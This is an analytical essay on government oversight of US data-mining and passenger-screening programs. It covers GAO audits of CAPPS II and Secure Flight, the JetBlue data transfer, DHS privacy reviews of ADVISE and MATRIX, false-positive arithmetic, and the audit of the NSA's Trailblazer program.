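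The 32 records came from the itineraries of TSA employees and contractor staff who had volunteered them. The TSA estimated it needed 1.5 million real passenger records for a proper test. The finished system had to handle 3.5 million risk assessments a day, with peaks of 300 a second.

GAO's findings on accuracy were nearly as bad. A senior program official said that the TSA had no indication of how accurate the government databases were. Each commercial company measured accuracy in its own way, so the auditors could not compare the results. The TSA had not yet run its own tests of the commercial data, but it expected them to show that the data was good enough.

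Some of the conditions conflicted. To protect privacy, the TSA planned to delete most passengers' data soon after their trips, so a passenger who complained a few weeks later might have had no record to appeal. The TSA could have scored her details again, but its formulas kept changing, so the second result might not have matched the first.

DHS reasonably replied that a system still under development could not have met every condition. But it also described CAPPS II as a working, fully integrated system. GAO called that misleading, because the system ran only in simulation and the TSA had not yet fully connected it to the commercial and government databases. On the day GAO's report came out, DHS announced an outside review board for CAPPS II. A month later, Rabkin and Powner testified for GAO before a House subcommittee that DHS had not said when the board would start or who would sit on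 it (*Aviation Security*, 2004).

Sabo told reporters that he did not think the report ended the program, and that he expected the TSA to keep planning. The law allowed testing, but the TSA needed passenger data to test and had none it could use. The two airlines and the reservation company it had approached had all backed out over privacy concerns, at least one of them after bad publicity.

### JetBlue and Torch Concepts

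JetBlue had agreed to help test CAPPS II but withdrew in September 2003, when the public learned that its passengers' records had been used a year earlier in an unrelated Army project. The DHS Privacy Office's *Report to the Public on Events Surrounding jetBlue Data Transfer* (2004) reconstructs the events.

In late 2001 Torch Concepts, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, offered the Pentagon software to predict which people seeking to enter a military base were dangerous. The Pentagon added Torch as a subcontractor to another firm's existing contract in March 2002. Torch needed a large national database to test its idea, but it got no data from several federal agencies, and American Airlines and Delta turned it down. Torch asked members of Congress to intervene. At least one airline said it would share data only if the TSA or its parent department approved.

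On July 30, 2002, a fairly new TSA employee wrote to JetBlue asking it to give archived passenger data to the Defense Department. Senior officials do not appear to have approved the letter. In September Acxiom, a data company that worked for JetBlue, gave Torch five million records covering more than 1.5 million passengers. Torch then bought more information from Acxiom, including Social Security numbers, incomes, occupations and numbers of children.

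Torch removed names and other identifiers before running its tests. But its slides for a conference in spring 2003 showed the addresses and Social Security numbers linked to one traveler, apparently without the name. Torch also claimed in the slides that "known airline terrorists appear readily distinguishable" from normal JetBlue passengers. This proved very little, because Torch's own documents described the passengers as "tourist-like," flying between a limited number of places, and almost any hijacker would stand out from such a group.

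No overseer discovered the transfer. Members of the public who opposed JetBlue's role in CAPPS II found the slides on the internet.

The Privacy Office concluded that the TSA had not violated the Privacy Act, because the records went straight from Acxiom to Torch and never entered the TSA's files. It also found that JetBlue would probably not have shared the records without the TSA's help, and that the TSA employees involved had acted "without appropriate regard for individual privacy interests." It required those employees to take privacy training and referred the matter to the DHS inspector general. It had no authority over the Pentagon or its contractors, so it did not judge the conduct of the people who had requested and used the data. Passengers sued, but a court dismissed the case, according to the blog post *court dismiss jet blue privacy suit* (2005).

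The Privacy Office accepted that Torch's work was separate from CAPPS II, although TSA officials were interested in the results. According to a DHS letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the TSA wanted to learn about Torch's approach because it was still considering ideas for CAPPS II.

In March 2005 the department's acting inspector general, Richard Skinner, reported that the TSA had misinformed the public, the press and Congress about its part in obtaining data on 12 million passengers to test a screening system. Skinner attributed this to officials' incomplete understanding of the facts, according to CBS News' *Airline Passenger Privacy Betrayed*. His finding is hard to reconcile with what the overseers had published in February 2004. The Privacy Office had seen no evidence that anyone had tested CAPPS II on passenger data, and GAO had reported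 that the TSA could not obtain any. Both had relied in part on what TSA officials told them.

### Secure Flight and the commercial data test

DHS canceled CAPPS II in August 2004. GAO later wrote, on the recommendations page for *Aviation Security*, that its work was part of the reason. The airlines' refusal to supply data probably mattered at least as much. GAO also marked all seven of its recommendations for CAPPS II as implemented, on the grounds that the successor program was following them.

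Secure Flight succeeded CAPPS II. In July 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had recommended that the government take over the airlines' job of checking passengers against watch lists. The airlines' lists left out some suspects because officials did not want to share intelligence with private firms and foreign countries. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) describes a system built around that one job, without the CAPPS II risk score. The TSA left open the possibility of absorbing the old CAPPS rules, and of using commercial data if tests showed that it improved security.

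Congress renewed the conditions in October 2004 and added two, on reliable cost estimates and on states with unusual air travel needs. In March 2005 GAO found that the TSA had met one of the ten, again the requirement for an oversight board, and was working on the rest. The planned launch had already slipped by about four months, to August 2005.

The TSA had meanwhile started testing commercial data. According to a later TSA notice, it published a description of the test records and a privacy impact assessment on September 24, 2004. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005), a letter sent to Congress on July 22, 2005, as part of a review Congress had required, reported that the tests went beyond what the TSA's public notices had described. A contractor working for the TSA had collected more than 100 million commercial records, with names, birth dates and phone numbers, without telling the public.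 Nextgov's *Secure Flight increases privacy protections* (2005) reported that the TSA wanted the records to reduce mistakes in matching travelers to the watch lists. The TSA had also stored commercial data after stating in its notices that it would not, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2005).

The Privacy Act worked better in the Secure Flight tests than it had with JetBlue. In the JetBlue case, Torch was the Pentagon's subcontractor, so the TSA could help it get the data without taking on any duty under the Act. In the Secure Flight tests, the contractor was collecting records on the TSA's behalf, so the TSA was responsible for the missing notice. After GAO raised the problem, the TSA corrected its notices and promised that its privacy officer and general counsel would decide whether future changes needed new ones. The public still had no chance to object before the collection.

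In December 2006, the DHS Privacy Office similarly concluded that the notices had not identified all the commercial data used in the tests, as Route Fifty's *DHS* (2006) reported. By then the TSA had also heard from an outside panel, the Secure Flight Working Group, and had suspended development of the system to rethink it.

### Why the error rate mattered

The condition on database errors dealt with false positives, which greatly outnumber correct matches in any search for very rare people. Suppose that 300 million people include 3,000 terrorists, and that a test catches 99 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would catch 2,970 terrorists and wrongly flag about 3 million other people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

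Making the test better at catching terrorists hardly helps, because even if it caught all 3,000, the list would still contain 3 million innocent people. It would help more to wrongly flag far fewer people or to search a group in which terrorists are less rare.

Jonas and Harper (2006) based their case against pattern-based searches on this arithmetic in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, who had defended the ban on Total Information Awareness, had since joined the Cato Institute. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A test with the same error rates, given to the whole country, would find 297,000 sick people and send almost 3 million healthy people for a biopsy. Terrorism is far rarer than that, and they also stressed that there were few past attacks to learn from.

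After September 11, Hank Asher of Seisint, the company behind MATRIX, produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Identifying those five before the attack would have been a remarkable success, but Asher made the list when the hijackers' identities and methods were already known, and more than 99 percent of the names were still wrong.

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects instead. The CIA had linked two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, to al-Qaeda well before the attacks, and the FBI began looking for them in August 2001. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent flyer account. A private investigator with access to a reseller's database might have found the two men easily, and their connections could have led to the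 others.

Following links from a known suspect avoids most of the false positive problem because plotters make up a larger share of the people searched. Suppose that 1,000 people have some tie to a known plotter and ten of them are in the plot. Plotters are then one in 100 of the people searched, instead of one in 100,000. The same test catches about ten plotters and wrongly flags about ten other people, so half the flags are correct. This method will not find a plotter who has no tie to anyone the authorities already suspect.

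Taipale, who answered Jonas and Harper at a Senate hearing in January 2007, accepted the basic arithmetic. In his own example, a test that is 99.9 percent accurate still flags 300,000 innocent people along with 2,997 terrorists. But he argued that a sensible agency would screen in stages, using the results of each stage to choose whom to examine more closely in the next, rather than act on every result of a single test.

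The arithmetic can support him. If the 3 million flagged people go through a second test that is just as accurate but makes different mistakes, about 30,000 innocent people and 2,940 terrorists remain, so about one flag in 11 is correct. A third such test leaves about 300 innocent people and 2,911 terrorists, so more than 90 percent of the flags are correct.

This depends on the tests making different mistakes. If a data company has mixed up one man's file with another's, every test that uses the file will repeat the error, and three stages will do little more than one. Terrorists who behave normally may slip past all of them. Taipale relied mainly on a modeling study by Ted Senator, who had managed one of the Total Information Awareness projects. Taipale conceded that real systems needed more research. He also proposed following links from confirmed terrorists at each stage to find people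 the earlier stages had missed. So both sides agreed on link analysis but disagreed about whether patterns could identify the first suspects.

Taipale also wanted automated matches to prompt further investigation and never to trigger serious consequences by themselves. CAPPS II would have been hard to reconcile with that rule, since a passenger with the worst rating would have been denied a boarding pass before any police officer looked at her case.

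The 2008 National Research Council committee doubted pattern-based searches, which put it closer to Jonas and Harper. It advised testing such programs before deploying them, roughly what section 519 had required of CAPPS II five years earlier. Few other programs were publicly tested this way. Harper (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, told senators that secrecy made it hard to find out which programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked. The FBI's later figures on how often NSA tips proved useful are a rare exception.

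### The 2009 review

On September 24, 2008, DHS certified that Secure Flight met all ten conditions. But GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that the auditors told congressional staff in January 2009 that the TSA had generally not achieved five of them, which covered testing, safeguards against abuse, protection from hackers, privacy, and cost and schedule.

DHS plainly certified the testing condition too early. The TSA's own plan called for a stress test, which pushes a system beyond its expected load to see where it breaks, but the TSA had instead run a "limit test" that stayed within the expected load. It had also left 10 of the 14 performance requirements untested. After the briefing, the TSA ran the missing tests and supplied more documents.

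| Review | Conditions met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 (CAPPS II) | 1 of 8 | | 7 |
| March 2005 | 1 of 10 | 9 under way | |
| Early January 2009 | 5 of 10 | | 5 |
| Late January 2009 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| April 2009 | 9 of 10 | 1 | |

The TSA started using Secure Flight in late January, on some domestic flights of one airline. GAO had concluded by then that the TSA had done enough to begin, although one condition remained unmet and three were only partly met. By April the only condition still open was the one on cost and schedule, which GAO called "conditionally achieved" because the TSA had plans for the unfinished work.

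The false positive condition now applied much more narrowly, to passengers wrongly matched to a watch list. Secure Flight scores how closely each passenger's details match a watch-list entry. If the TSA raises the threshold for a match from 85 to 95, it flags fewer innocent people but risks letting a listed person through. The TSA reduced false positives mainly by requiring airlines to collect dates of birth. Passengers it had wrongly matched could also apply for a number to give when booking, which was meant to clear them in advance. TSA officials told GAO that a January 2009 test had met their agency's target for false positives.

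The tests for missed matches were less reassuring. A contractor ran a simulated passenger list against a simulated watch list, and Secure Flight missed some of the matches the contractor found. The contractor had allowed a wider range of birth dates than the TSA did. The TSA's intelligence officials decided the misses were an acceptable risk, because a wider range would flag too many innocent people. GAO accepted this but recommended that the TSA keep measuring both kinds of error together, since reducing one tends to increase the other.

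*GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight*, by the privacy campaigners Papers, Please!, argued that the auditors had defined the conditions very differently from what Congress probably meant. The criticism has some merit. The law's test was whether errors would cause a significant number of passengers to suffer mistaken treatment, but GAO checked whether the TSA had completed "key activities" in line with federal guidelines, and it relied on TSA officials' account of their own test for the false positive rate. Still, Congress had written the condition for a system that would judge strangers using commercial data. Secure Flight compared names and birth dates with a list, which left much less scope for error. GAO had also rejected the department's certificate and got the TSA to run a stress test within four months.

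### What the method achieved and what it cost

Passengers got a narrower system, Secure Flight, which did not score every traveler's risk, and the TSA had to build a way to correct mistaken matches. Sabo's conditions were only one cause. The JetBlue affair had frightened the airlines, and the September 11 commission had asked for the kind of list-matching that the TSA adopted. But the conditions forced the TSA to show evidence at each step, and GAO's repeated visits exposed the commercial data test, which the TSA's notices had concealed.

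The method suited a program that was mostly unclassified. GAO could interview the staff, read the test plans and publish the results. Congress applied the conditions to the successor to CAPPS II, so GAO's reviews continued after CAPPS II ended. The audit of Total Information Awareness, by contrast, came out only after the ban.

The TSA had planned to start CAPPS II with one airline in November 2003, but Secure Flight did not start, also with one airline, until more than five years later. By then the TSA had received about $300 million for the program. Meanwhile, airlines kept checking passengers against the incomplete lists that the commission had criticized. The TSA caused most of the delay itself, since the auditors kept finding unfinished plans and untested software, and the agency halted the work in 2006.

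The eight conditions also did not apply to the old CAPPS, which airlines were still running alongside Secure Flight in 2009. Yet by the TSA's estimates, the old system picked out at least five times as many passengers as CAPPS II would have.

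## Privacy reviews and public inventories of data mining

GAO examined CAPPS II and Secure Flight from outside, after the TSA had started building them. DHS's own privacy office was supposed to act earlier, reviewing and approving the plan for any new system before any part of the department loaded personal data into it. DHS nevertheless ran an analysis tool called ADVISE on real people's records for about two years without a finished review. MATRIX, the police database that Seisint built, did not need a review because the states ran it and the federal government only paid for it.

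### How a review works

A review starts with a short form called a privacy threshold analysis. If customs officers want software that looks for smuggling in shipping records, for example, the project manager uses the form to state what the software will do and whether it will hold anything that could identify a person. If the privacy office agrees that it will hold no such information, the review ends. Otherwise the team writes a full privacy impact assessment, which at DHS must also state whether the software looks for previously unknown patterns. The chief privacy officer approves the assessment, and the privacy office publishes it.

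DHS required privacy assessments even for national security systems, which the law exempted, but it could keep classified assessments secret. Its guidance also required teams to finish the assessment before a pilot test. In principle, the chief privacy officer could hold up any DHS system that used personal data, including secret ones, by refusing to sign its assessment.

The DHS Privacy Office could review a system only after learning that it existed. The office's *2007 Data Mining Report* lists budget requests, the security certification that federal systems need, and reviews of technology spending as places it looked. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *ADVISE Could Support Intelligence Analysis More Effectively* (2007), the office had only two people in 2003, the chief privacy officer and one assistant. They reviewed only projects with a completed business case, the document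 that justifies a technology purchase. The managers of ADVISE had not written one because they did not know they had to.

### What ADVISE did

The department's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, began ADVISE in early 2003. The national laboratories that built it had already developed similar tools for an intelligence agency. GAO's *Data Mining* (2007) describes ADVISE's three layers.

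- The information layer loaded databases, watch lists, news feeds and reports, and sorted their contents into people, places, organizations and the relationships among them. It labeled items to show whether they concerned a US person, and gave each a confidence score between -1 and 1.
- The knowledge layer joined everything into one large graph, with a point for each person or thing and a line for each connection.
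- The application layer was what the analyst used. She could ask for everything connected with one man, or for everyone who had visited a certain city in a certain month. She could also set a standing alert, such as one for anybody traveling from the United States to the Middle East in the next six months.

ADVISE joined records by exact matches and could not tell apart people with similar identifying details. If one David Lee were a student in Ohio and another were on a watch list, the software could treat them as the same man and show an analyst the student linked to all the suspect's addresses and associates. The software scored individual facts for reliability but had no way to measure how reliable a connection was.

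GAO reported in February 2007 that nobody had done a privacy impact assessment of ADVISE. The privacy office had told the directorate that the tool did not need one because it contained no personal data until an office loaded some, and each office that adopted ADVISE would do its own assessment then. GAO answered that federal guidance called for an assessment when development began, and that adding safeguards later could be expensive. It recommended an immediate assessment and suggested built-in controls. For example, the software could make an analyst state the purpose of a search, and could then check it against the purposes for which agencies had collected the data.

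The department was right that no single assessment could have covered every later use. But the inability to tell similar people apart was a flaw in the tool itself. GAO found it without looking at any live data, and an early assessment could have found it too.

### Pilots on real records

GAO described the department's uses of ADVISE as still in development, but it had not examined the one in DHS's intelligence office. The inspector general examined it and found that three pilots had been running on live personal data since late 2004 or January 2005. The directorate did not submit the first privacy threshold form until June 2006, and the full assessments followed between January and March 2007. Its managers had thought the offices that owned the data were responsible for privacy paperwork. DARPA's managers had taken a similar view of Total Information Awareness.

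The privacy office did not know that the pilots were using live data. In July 2006, when the pilots had been running for at least 18 months, the office told Congress that the ADVISE tool alone did not perform data mining.

Jay Cohen, the head of the directorate, rejected most of the inspector general's findings. He called the tool "little more than an empty framework" and said nobody had broken privacy laws, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system* (August 2007). He also said the pilots had used the data only briefly and never to make decisions. The inspector general replied that the pilots had used it for one to two years, and at least once to produce classified intelligence.

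The privacy office then went through the deployments one by one. The table summarizes the results in the DHS Privacy Office's *ADVISE Report* (2007).

| Deployment | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center at Johns Hopkins University | Invented records | No assessment needed |
| Study of terrorists' access to weapons of mass destruction | Classified messages, with information on foreigners | Required assessment missing |
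| Biodefense system | None yet, according to the directorate | On hold |
| Cargo alerts for customs officers | About 3.6 million trade records | Impossible to tell, because staff had erased the data |
| Demonstration for immigration officers | Samples from up to eight sources, including the No Fly List | Required assessment missing |
| Intelligence office pilot | Watch lists, foreign students' records, border incidents, intelligence reports | Required assessment missing |

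The privacy office and the inspector general disagreed about the biodefense system. The directorate told the privacy office that only a future version would use ADVISE. The inspector general's staff visited the center, saw a demonstration of the pilot and found that it held personal information. They also had a document showing that the pilot had been operating since 2004. The inspector general's account is more convincing because the privacy office relied on what the directorate told it.

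Erasing the cargo data protected anyone named in it, but also kept the office from checking whether it named anyone. Officials involved in the immigration demonstration, which showed foreign students linked to more than one driver's license, could not say how much data they had loaded. An unnamed senior official told The Christian Science Monitor, "We have no idea what information or how much was used."

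The privacy office found no breach of the Privacy Act. It concluded that published notices for existing databases covered the records wherever the act applied. The notice for the No Fly List, for instance, allowed the government to share the list to test screening technology. So the department had met its duty to notify the public, but the notices were of little use to anyone trying to learn what ADVISE did with the records.

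### Why ADVISE ended

The directorate suspended the pilots in March 2007, a month after GAO's report, until it could complete the assessments. The privacy office later said they could restart once the paperwork was done, and recommended testing with invented data first. The program had ended by December. Route Fifty's *Despite controversy, DHS continues use of data mining* (2007) reported that the directorate was still doing related research on displaying data, using only fake records. According to *Analysis Dissemination Visualization Insight and Semantic Enhancement (ADVISE)*, a page by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, DHS scrapped the $42 million system in favor of commercial software.

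Privacy was probably not the main reason. The intelligence office was supposed to be the main customer, but only one or two of its analysts could use ADVISE at a time. The directorate had planned to load 15 data sources by 2007 but had loaded only seven small ones. With so little data, analysts learned no more from ADVISE than from Analyst's Notebook, a commercial program they already had. Installing ADVISE would have cost at least $1 million, and running it about $400,000 a year. The intelligence, customs and immigration offices declined to adopt it, though immigration officials liked its graphics. Analysts in the weapons pilot had done better, finding previously unknown links between organized crime and terrorism.

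A DHS official told GAO that the department had ended ADVISE because its priorities had changed and cheaper products were available. GAO closed both its recommendations as "not implemented." DHS never assessed the tool, but it wrote a guide to help engineers consider privacy when designing technology, and GAO welcomed the guide.

The reviews restrained the pilots, though late. The privacy office had the authority to stop the pilots before they started, but learned about them only after Congress had begun asking questions about data mining. The Christian Science Monitor had described ADVISE in February 2006, and that autumn Congress ordered the inspector general's audit.

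DHS later began reviewing systems a second time, after launch. In 2012 it approved an assessment of the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, a customs and border analysis system, on condition that the privacy office review the system within 12 months of it going into operation. That review ran from August 2013 to May 2014. The DHS Privacy Office's *Privacy Compliance Review for the Analytical Framework for Intelligence* found that the agency operating the system took care to protect privacy but had added new search, analysis and storage tools since launch. Assessments soon become outdated if they are not revised as systems change. The Office of Justice Programs' summary of GAO's September 2011 audit lists keeping privacy reviews up to date among the department's main difficulties.

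### MATRIX

MATRIX received its first federal money, $4 million from the Justice Department, in December 2002. In January 2003, Seisint's founder, Hank Asher, and Florida's governor, Jeb Bush, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on the project, according to press reports that Krouse (2004) cites in *The Multi-State Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange (MATRIX) Pilot Project*, a Congressional Research Service report. DHS added $8 million in July 2003. Both departments gave the money to a Florida nonprofit, the Institute for Intergovernmental Research, which hired Seisint. Florida's state police controlled access.

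Sixteen states, with more than half of the US population, originally took part in MATRIX. By August 2004 eleven had left, partly because participants at first had to hand their records over to a central database, which may have broken some states' privacy laws. Others worried about the cost, according to The Vindicator's *MATRIX Grant for terrorism database expires*. In April 2004 the board of state police officials that ran the project decided to let each state keep its own records and have the software search them remotely, but the states that had left did not come back.

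Because the federal government only funded MATRIX, no federal privacy official had to approve it. The board adopted a privacy policy in November 2003, four months after launch. It did not require audits until May 2004, and it let the states audit themselves. As far as the institute knew, only three did, though officers ran nearly 1.9 million queries during the pilot. Neither federal department carried out a formal audit. In February 2005 the board brought in privacy experts, who suggested that officers enter a case number before each search so that auditors could check the reason for it. The board agreed to require a case name, but the pilot ended on April 15, with four states still participating, before the board had fully carried out its reforms. Florida and Ohio signed their own contracts with LexisNexis, which had acquired Seisint in 2004, to keep searching their own data.

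In May 2004 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, asked the DHS chief privacy officer to investigate MATRIX. The DHS Privacy Office's *MATRIX Report* (2006) came out 31 months later. It concluded that MATRIX had failed largely because it had no comprehensive privacy policy from the start. It also found that MATRIX was not a data mining program, since officers used it to follow up specific investigations. Seventeen DHS investigators had licenses and together ran 11 queries.

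That is a fair account of how the police used MATRIX, but the office understated the reasons people distrusted the program. It blamed confusion and early misinformation, and left out the list of 120,000 names that Seisint had produced with its terrorism score. The ACLU had published Seisint's slides about that list along with its own request for an investigation. A better privacy policy would not have solved the states' problem with the central database.

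The office's most useful recommendation was to require privacy impact assessments for any federal contract or grant that supports an information system. This would have given DHS a chance to influence MATRIX before funding it. The office also recommended tamper-proof logs of who had viewed or changed the data.

### Counting the programs

A privacy office can review only the systems it knows about, and nobody had a full list. For *Data Mining* (2004), GAO asked 128 federal departments and agencies what data mining they were doing or planning. Fifty-two reported a total of 199 projects, 131 of them already operating. Sixty-nine said they had none, and seven did not answer.

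| Projects reported to GAO | Total | Using personal information |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 199 | 122 |
| Projects using private-sector data | 54 | 36 |
| Projects using other federal agencies' data | 77 | 46 |

Only 14 of the 199 data mining projects were for analyzing intelligence and detecting terrorism. The most common purpose, with 65 projects, was improving an agency's service or performance. The Pentagon alone had 14 projects for managing its staff.

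GAO's survey relied on agencies' technology chiefs to report their own projects. GAO also searched published literature for others and added those it found if the agency agreed. A news report reposted by the data mining newsletter KDnuggets (2004) pointed out that GAO had covered only unclassified work. The survey therefore missed classified programs, which outsiders were least likely to find.

GAO followed up in August 2005 with a closer look at selected projects. Three of the four responsible agencies had written privacy impact assessments, but none of the assessments met all the legal requirements.

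GAO's next audit, *Personal Information* (2006), examined the use of purchased data by the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and State and the Social Security Administration, which had spent about $30 million on contracts with information resellers. They used the data to find fugitives and witnesses, trace assets and detect prescription drug fraud, among other things. Koontz later told Congress that agencies were unsure whether privacy rules applied to data they had bought, so their public notices did not always mention it. The resellers generally limited people's access to their own files. A person whose file contained an error might therefore have no way to learn that the government was using it.

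### The 2007 reporting act

Congress tried to make the inventory permanent with the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act, which President Bush signed in August 2007 as part of a larger law based on the September 11 commission's recommendations. Every department or agency that used or developed data mining had to send Congress a public report each year, though it could put classified details in a separate annex. The report had to describe each program's technology, data and goals, and assess how well the program worked and how it affected privacy.

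The act's definition of data mining determined how much of this the public would see. It covered pattern-based searches for signs of terrorism or crime, but not searches that were subject-based or that used details of a specific person or group to retrieve information. It also excluded programs whose only purpose was to detect fraud against the government or protect its computers. More than half of the projects in GAO's 2004 survey would have fallen outside the definition because they concerned services, staffing or science.

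The DHS privacy office had already applied a similar definition, which Congress had set for the office's July 2007 data mining report. Under it, four programs from the previous year's report no longer qualified, including the immigration agency's Pattern Analysis and Information Collection System. The definition also excluded name-matching systems, such as one that checked airline crews against terrorist lists. The inspector general had listed that system as data mining a year earlier. Other programs that the previous report had left out now qualified, such as the scoring of cargo shipments. The privacy office was unsure whether ADVISE qualified, because that depended on the data loaded into it.

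There was a reasonable basis for leaving out subject-based searches, because they resemble ordinary detective work and produce fewer false positives. But if a suspect and each person in the chain of calls has called 40 others, the search can reach up to 1,600 people at the second step and 64,000 at the third. An agency could run that search every day without listing it in its yearly report, because it was subject-based. The intelligence director's office left out its link analysis on these grounds in 2009.

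The yearly reports therefore left out link analysis, watch-list matching and searches by name in data resellers' files, and they would not have included MATRIX. The omitted kinds of search were probably the most likely to affect a particular person.

The act has no end date, and DHS was still publishing its report more than a decade later. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many other agencies still comply, because each department reports separately and the act makes no office responsible for collecting the reports.

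## The classified audit of the NSA's Trailblazer program

The NSA's overseers had to work in secret, whereas GAO and the DHS privacy office published most of what they learned about ADVISE and MATRIX. In December 2004 the Defense Department's inspector general finished an audit of Trailblazer, the NSA's program for sorting intercepted communications, classified it top secret and printed 50 numbered copies. The auditors warned that the agency might be building the slower, costlier and less capable of two systems. The NSA rejected part of their advice, then abandoned Trailblazer around 2006. Prosecutors later charged one of the auditors' main sources under the Espionage Act. The public first saw the audit in 2011, with most of it blacked out.

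### Two systems for sifting internet traffic

In the mid-1990s the NSA still relied largely on analog equipment, while more and more of the world's communications were digital. An email crosses the internet as packets, small pieces mixed in with other traffic. To read it, an agency has to intercept the packets, put them back together, decide whether the message is worth keeping and store it where an analyst can find it.

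In 1996 Ed Loomis, a computer systems designer at the NSA, and his team started building software to do this automatically, which became ThinThread. William Binney, a mathematician and senior technical official, built the part that analyzed the traffic. Kirk Wiebe, a senior analyst, helped argue for the system inside the agency.

ThinThread's designers wanted it to keep very little data. If a man in Karachi whom the NSA already suspects emails someone in Ohio, the software reassembles the message, recognizes the suspect's address and records a link between the two accounts. It encrypts the Ohio address because that person may be American. The analyst learns that the suspect has a contact in the United States, but not who it is. The software does not keep unrelated emails on the same line.

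Trailblazer was far bigger. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, signed its charter in March 2000. It was supposed to handle telephone calls as well as internet traffic, use mostly commercial technology and give the whole agency one common system. The NSA did not expect it to start working until fiscal year 2009. SAIC, which was also building a troubled case-file system for the FBI, helped define the concept for Trailblazer. In 2002, SAIC led the team that won a $280 million contract for a demonstration version. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) reported that some of Hayden's senior officials had come from SAIC, which Loomis called "clearly an ethical problem."

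Diane Roark, a Republican aide on the House Intelligence Committee, helped steer about $3 million to ThinThread, according to Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11*. Patrick Eddington, who wrote the article, is a former CIA analyst who read the classified audit while working for a congressman. The NSA put a ThinThread prototype into use at one site in November 2000, but ended further development in August 2001, three weeks before the September 11 attacks. Soon afterwards it used parts of ThinThread, without the privacy protections, in its secret warrantless surveillance program. Binney, Loomis and Wiebe retired that October.

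### The complaint

In September 2002 the three men and Roark sent a complaint to the Defense Department's fraud and waste hotline. It was odd for a congressional aide to turn to a watchdog inside the executive branch, since Roark's committee authorized the NSA's budget and could demand its documents. Eddington blames the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, for not investigating fully.

The Intercept also counts Thomas Drake, a senior NSA manager, among the complainants. In Eddington's more detailed account, Drake did not sign the complaint. He was still at the agency, running what remained of ThinThread, and became the auditors' key source.

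The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) lists the allegations:

- Trailblazer had wasted money, in an amount that censors removed.
- The NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs.
- It had modified or suppressed studies.
- It had done something else concerning ThinThread, which censors also removed.

The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004, reading plans, contracts and earlier reviews and interviewing NSA and contractor staff. Others had raised doubts before them. In July 2001 a team of outside engineers, reporting at the House committee's direction, had found Trailblazer poorly executed. Congress had complained in the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2002 that the NSA was making only modest progress against the global network, the area most important to its future.

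Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked not to be named because they feared reprisals from management. The auditors agreed, and often combined several people's accounts in one paragraph. This protected the sources but made the findings harder for the NSA to answer and for anyone else to assess.

### What the auditors concluded

The auditors' main conclusions were that the NSA was using resources inefficiently on a system "not capable of fully exploiting the digital network intelligence available to analysts," and that the agency's larger modernization effort might produce a less capable system that would "take longer and cost significantly more to develop." Both quotations appear in *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. According to Eddington, who had the less censored text,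 the auditors also judged ThinThread the better solution, wanted the NSA to deploy it, and concluded that management had deliberately left it out as an alternative.

The NSA objected strongly. Hayden told the auditors that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's course. Managers called parts of the draft wrong or misleading. They pointed out that Trailblazer was also meant to change how the agency worked, and said it had already delivered significant capabilities. They asked the auditors to emphasize that the NSA valued ThinThread. The agency rejected two of the six recommendations and partly accepted the other four.

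NSA managers protested that the draft accused Trailblazer of wasting money, but they had misread it. The auditors replied that the phrase only described an allegation in the complaint. The auditors stood by their statement that the NSA had modified or suppressed the studies. They said they had documented information to support it, but would not identify the sources because of the risk of reprisal. The emptywheel blog post *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer* reads this as confirmation that managers hid unfavorable test results. That is probably right, though outsiders have never seen the evidence.

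The auditors set out only to evaluate a hotline complaint about a purchase, so they did not review the agency's management controls, the procedures meant to catch waste and errors. They also did not fully review privacy. Eddington quotes the auditors on what the NSA's lawyers had told them about the rules for Americans' data, but the released text does not assess how well Trailblazer or ThinThread would protect that data. This gap was serious because privacy was one of the main reasons ThinThread's builders thought their system was better.

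### Hayden's defense

In his 2016 memoir, which Just Security quotes at length, Hayden described Trailblazer as "more a venture capital fund than a single program," with money going into many initiatives. He conceded that some of the criticism was fair and gave three reasons for rejecting ThinThread.

His first objection was that ThinThread was inaccurate. At the test site in Yakima, Washington, it took several months to learn a single target, then did little better than a person would have and flagged too many messages with no intelligence value. Eddington responds by citing an analyst who had used ThinThread and told the auditors that it gave him intelligence he could not get before. Both accounts could be true, because a tool can find new intelligence and still flag too many useless messages. Neither side has published an error rate.

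Hayden also said that his best technical people considered parts of ThinThread elegant but thought it "just wouldn't scale." According to Eddington, the auditors disagreed. NSA testers had examined the system in March 2002, before a planned deployment, and the audit reproduces much of what they found.

| Subject | What the NSA's testers found in March 2002 |
|---|---|
| Technology | No technical obstacle; work with the pilot site was going smoothly |
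| Documentation | No user manual, program plan or written goals |
| Deployment | The team had concentrated on the pilot site and had not defined who would do what elsewhere |
| Support | No formal way to report a fault; a user had to know somebody on the team |
| Measurement | No way to tell whether the system was succeeding or failing |
| Staffing | Too few people to install and support it |

The testers called the gaps in documentation, deployment planning and staffing serious risks. This partly supports Hayden, because ThinThread in 2002 was a prototype that a handful of specialists kept going. But the gaps were missing manuals and people, which cost little to fix by the standards of a program like Trailblazer. The NSA had caused some of the shortage itself, because it had stopped development seven months earlier and the three men who knew the system best had left. As emptywheel noted,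 the censors left in several comments on ThinThread's limitations while removing much of the context, so the public text probably makes the system look worse than the full text does.

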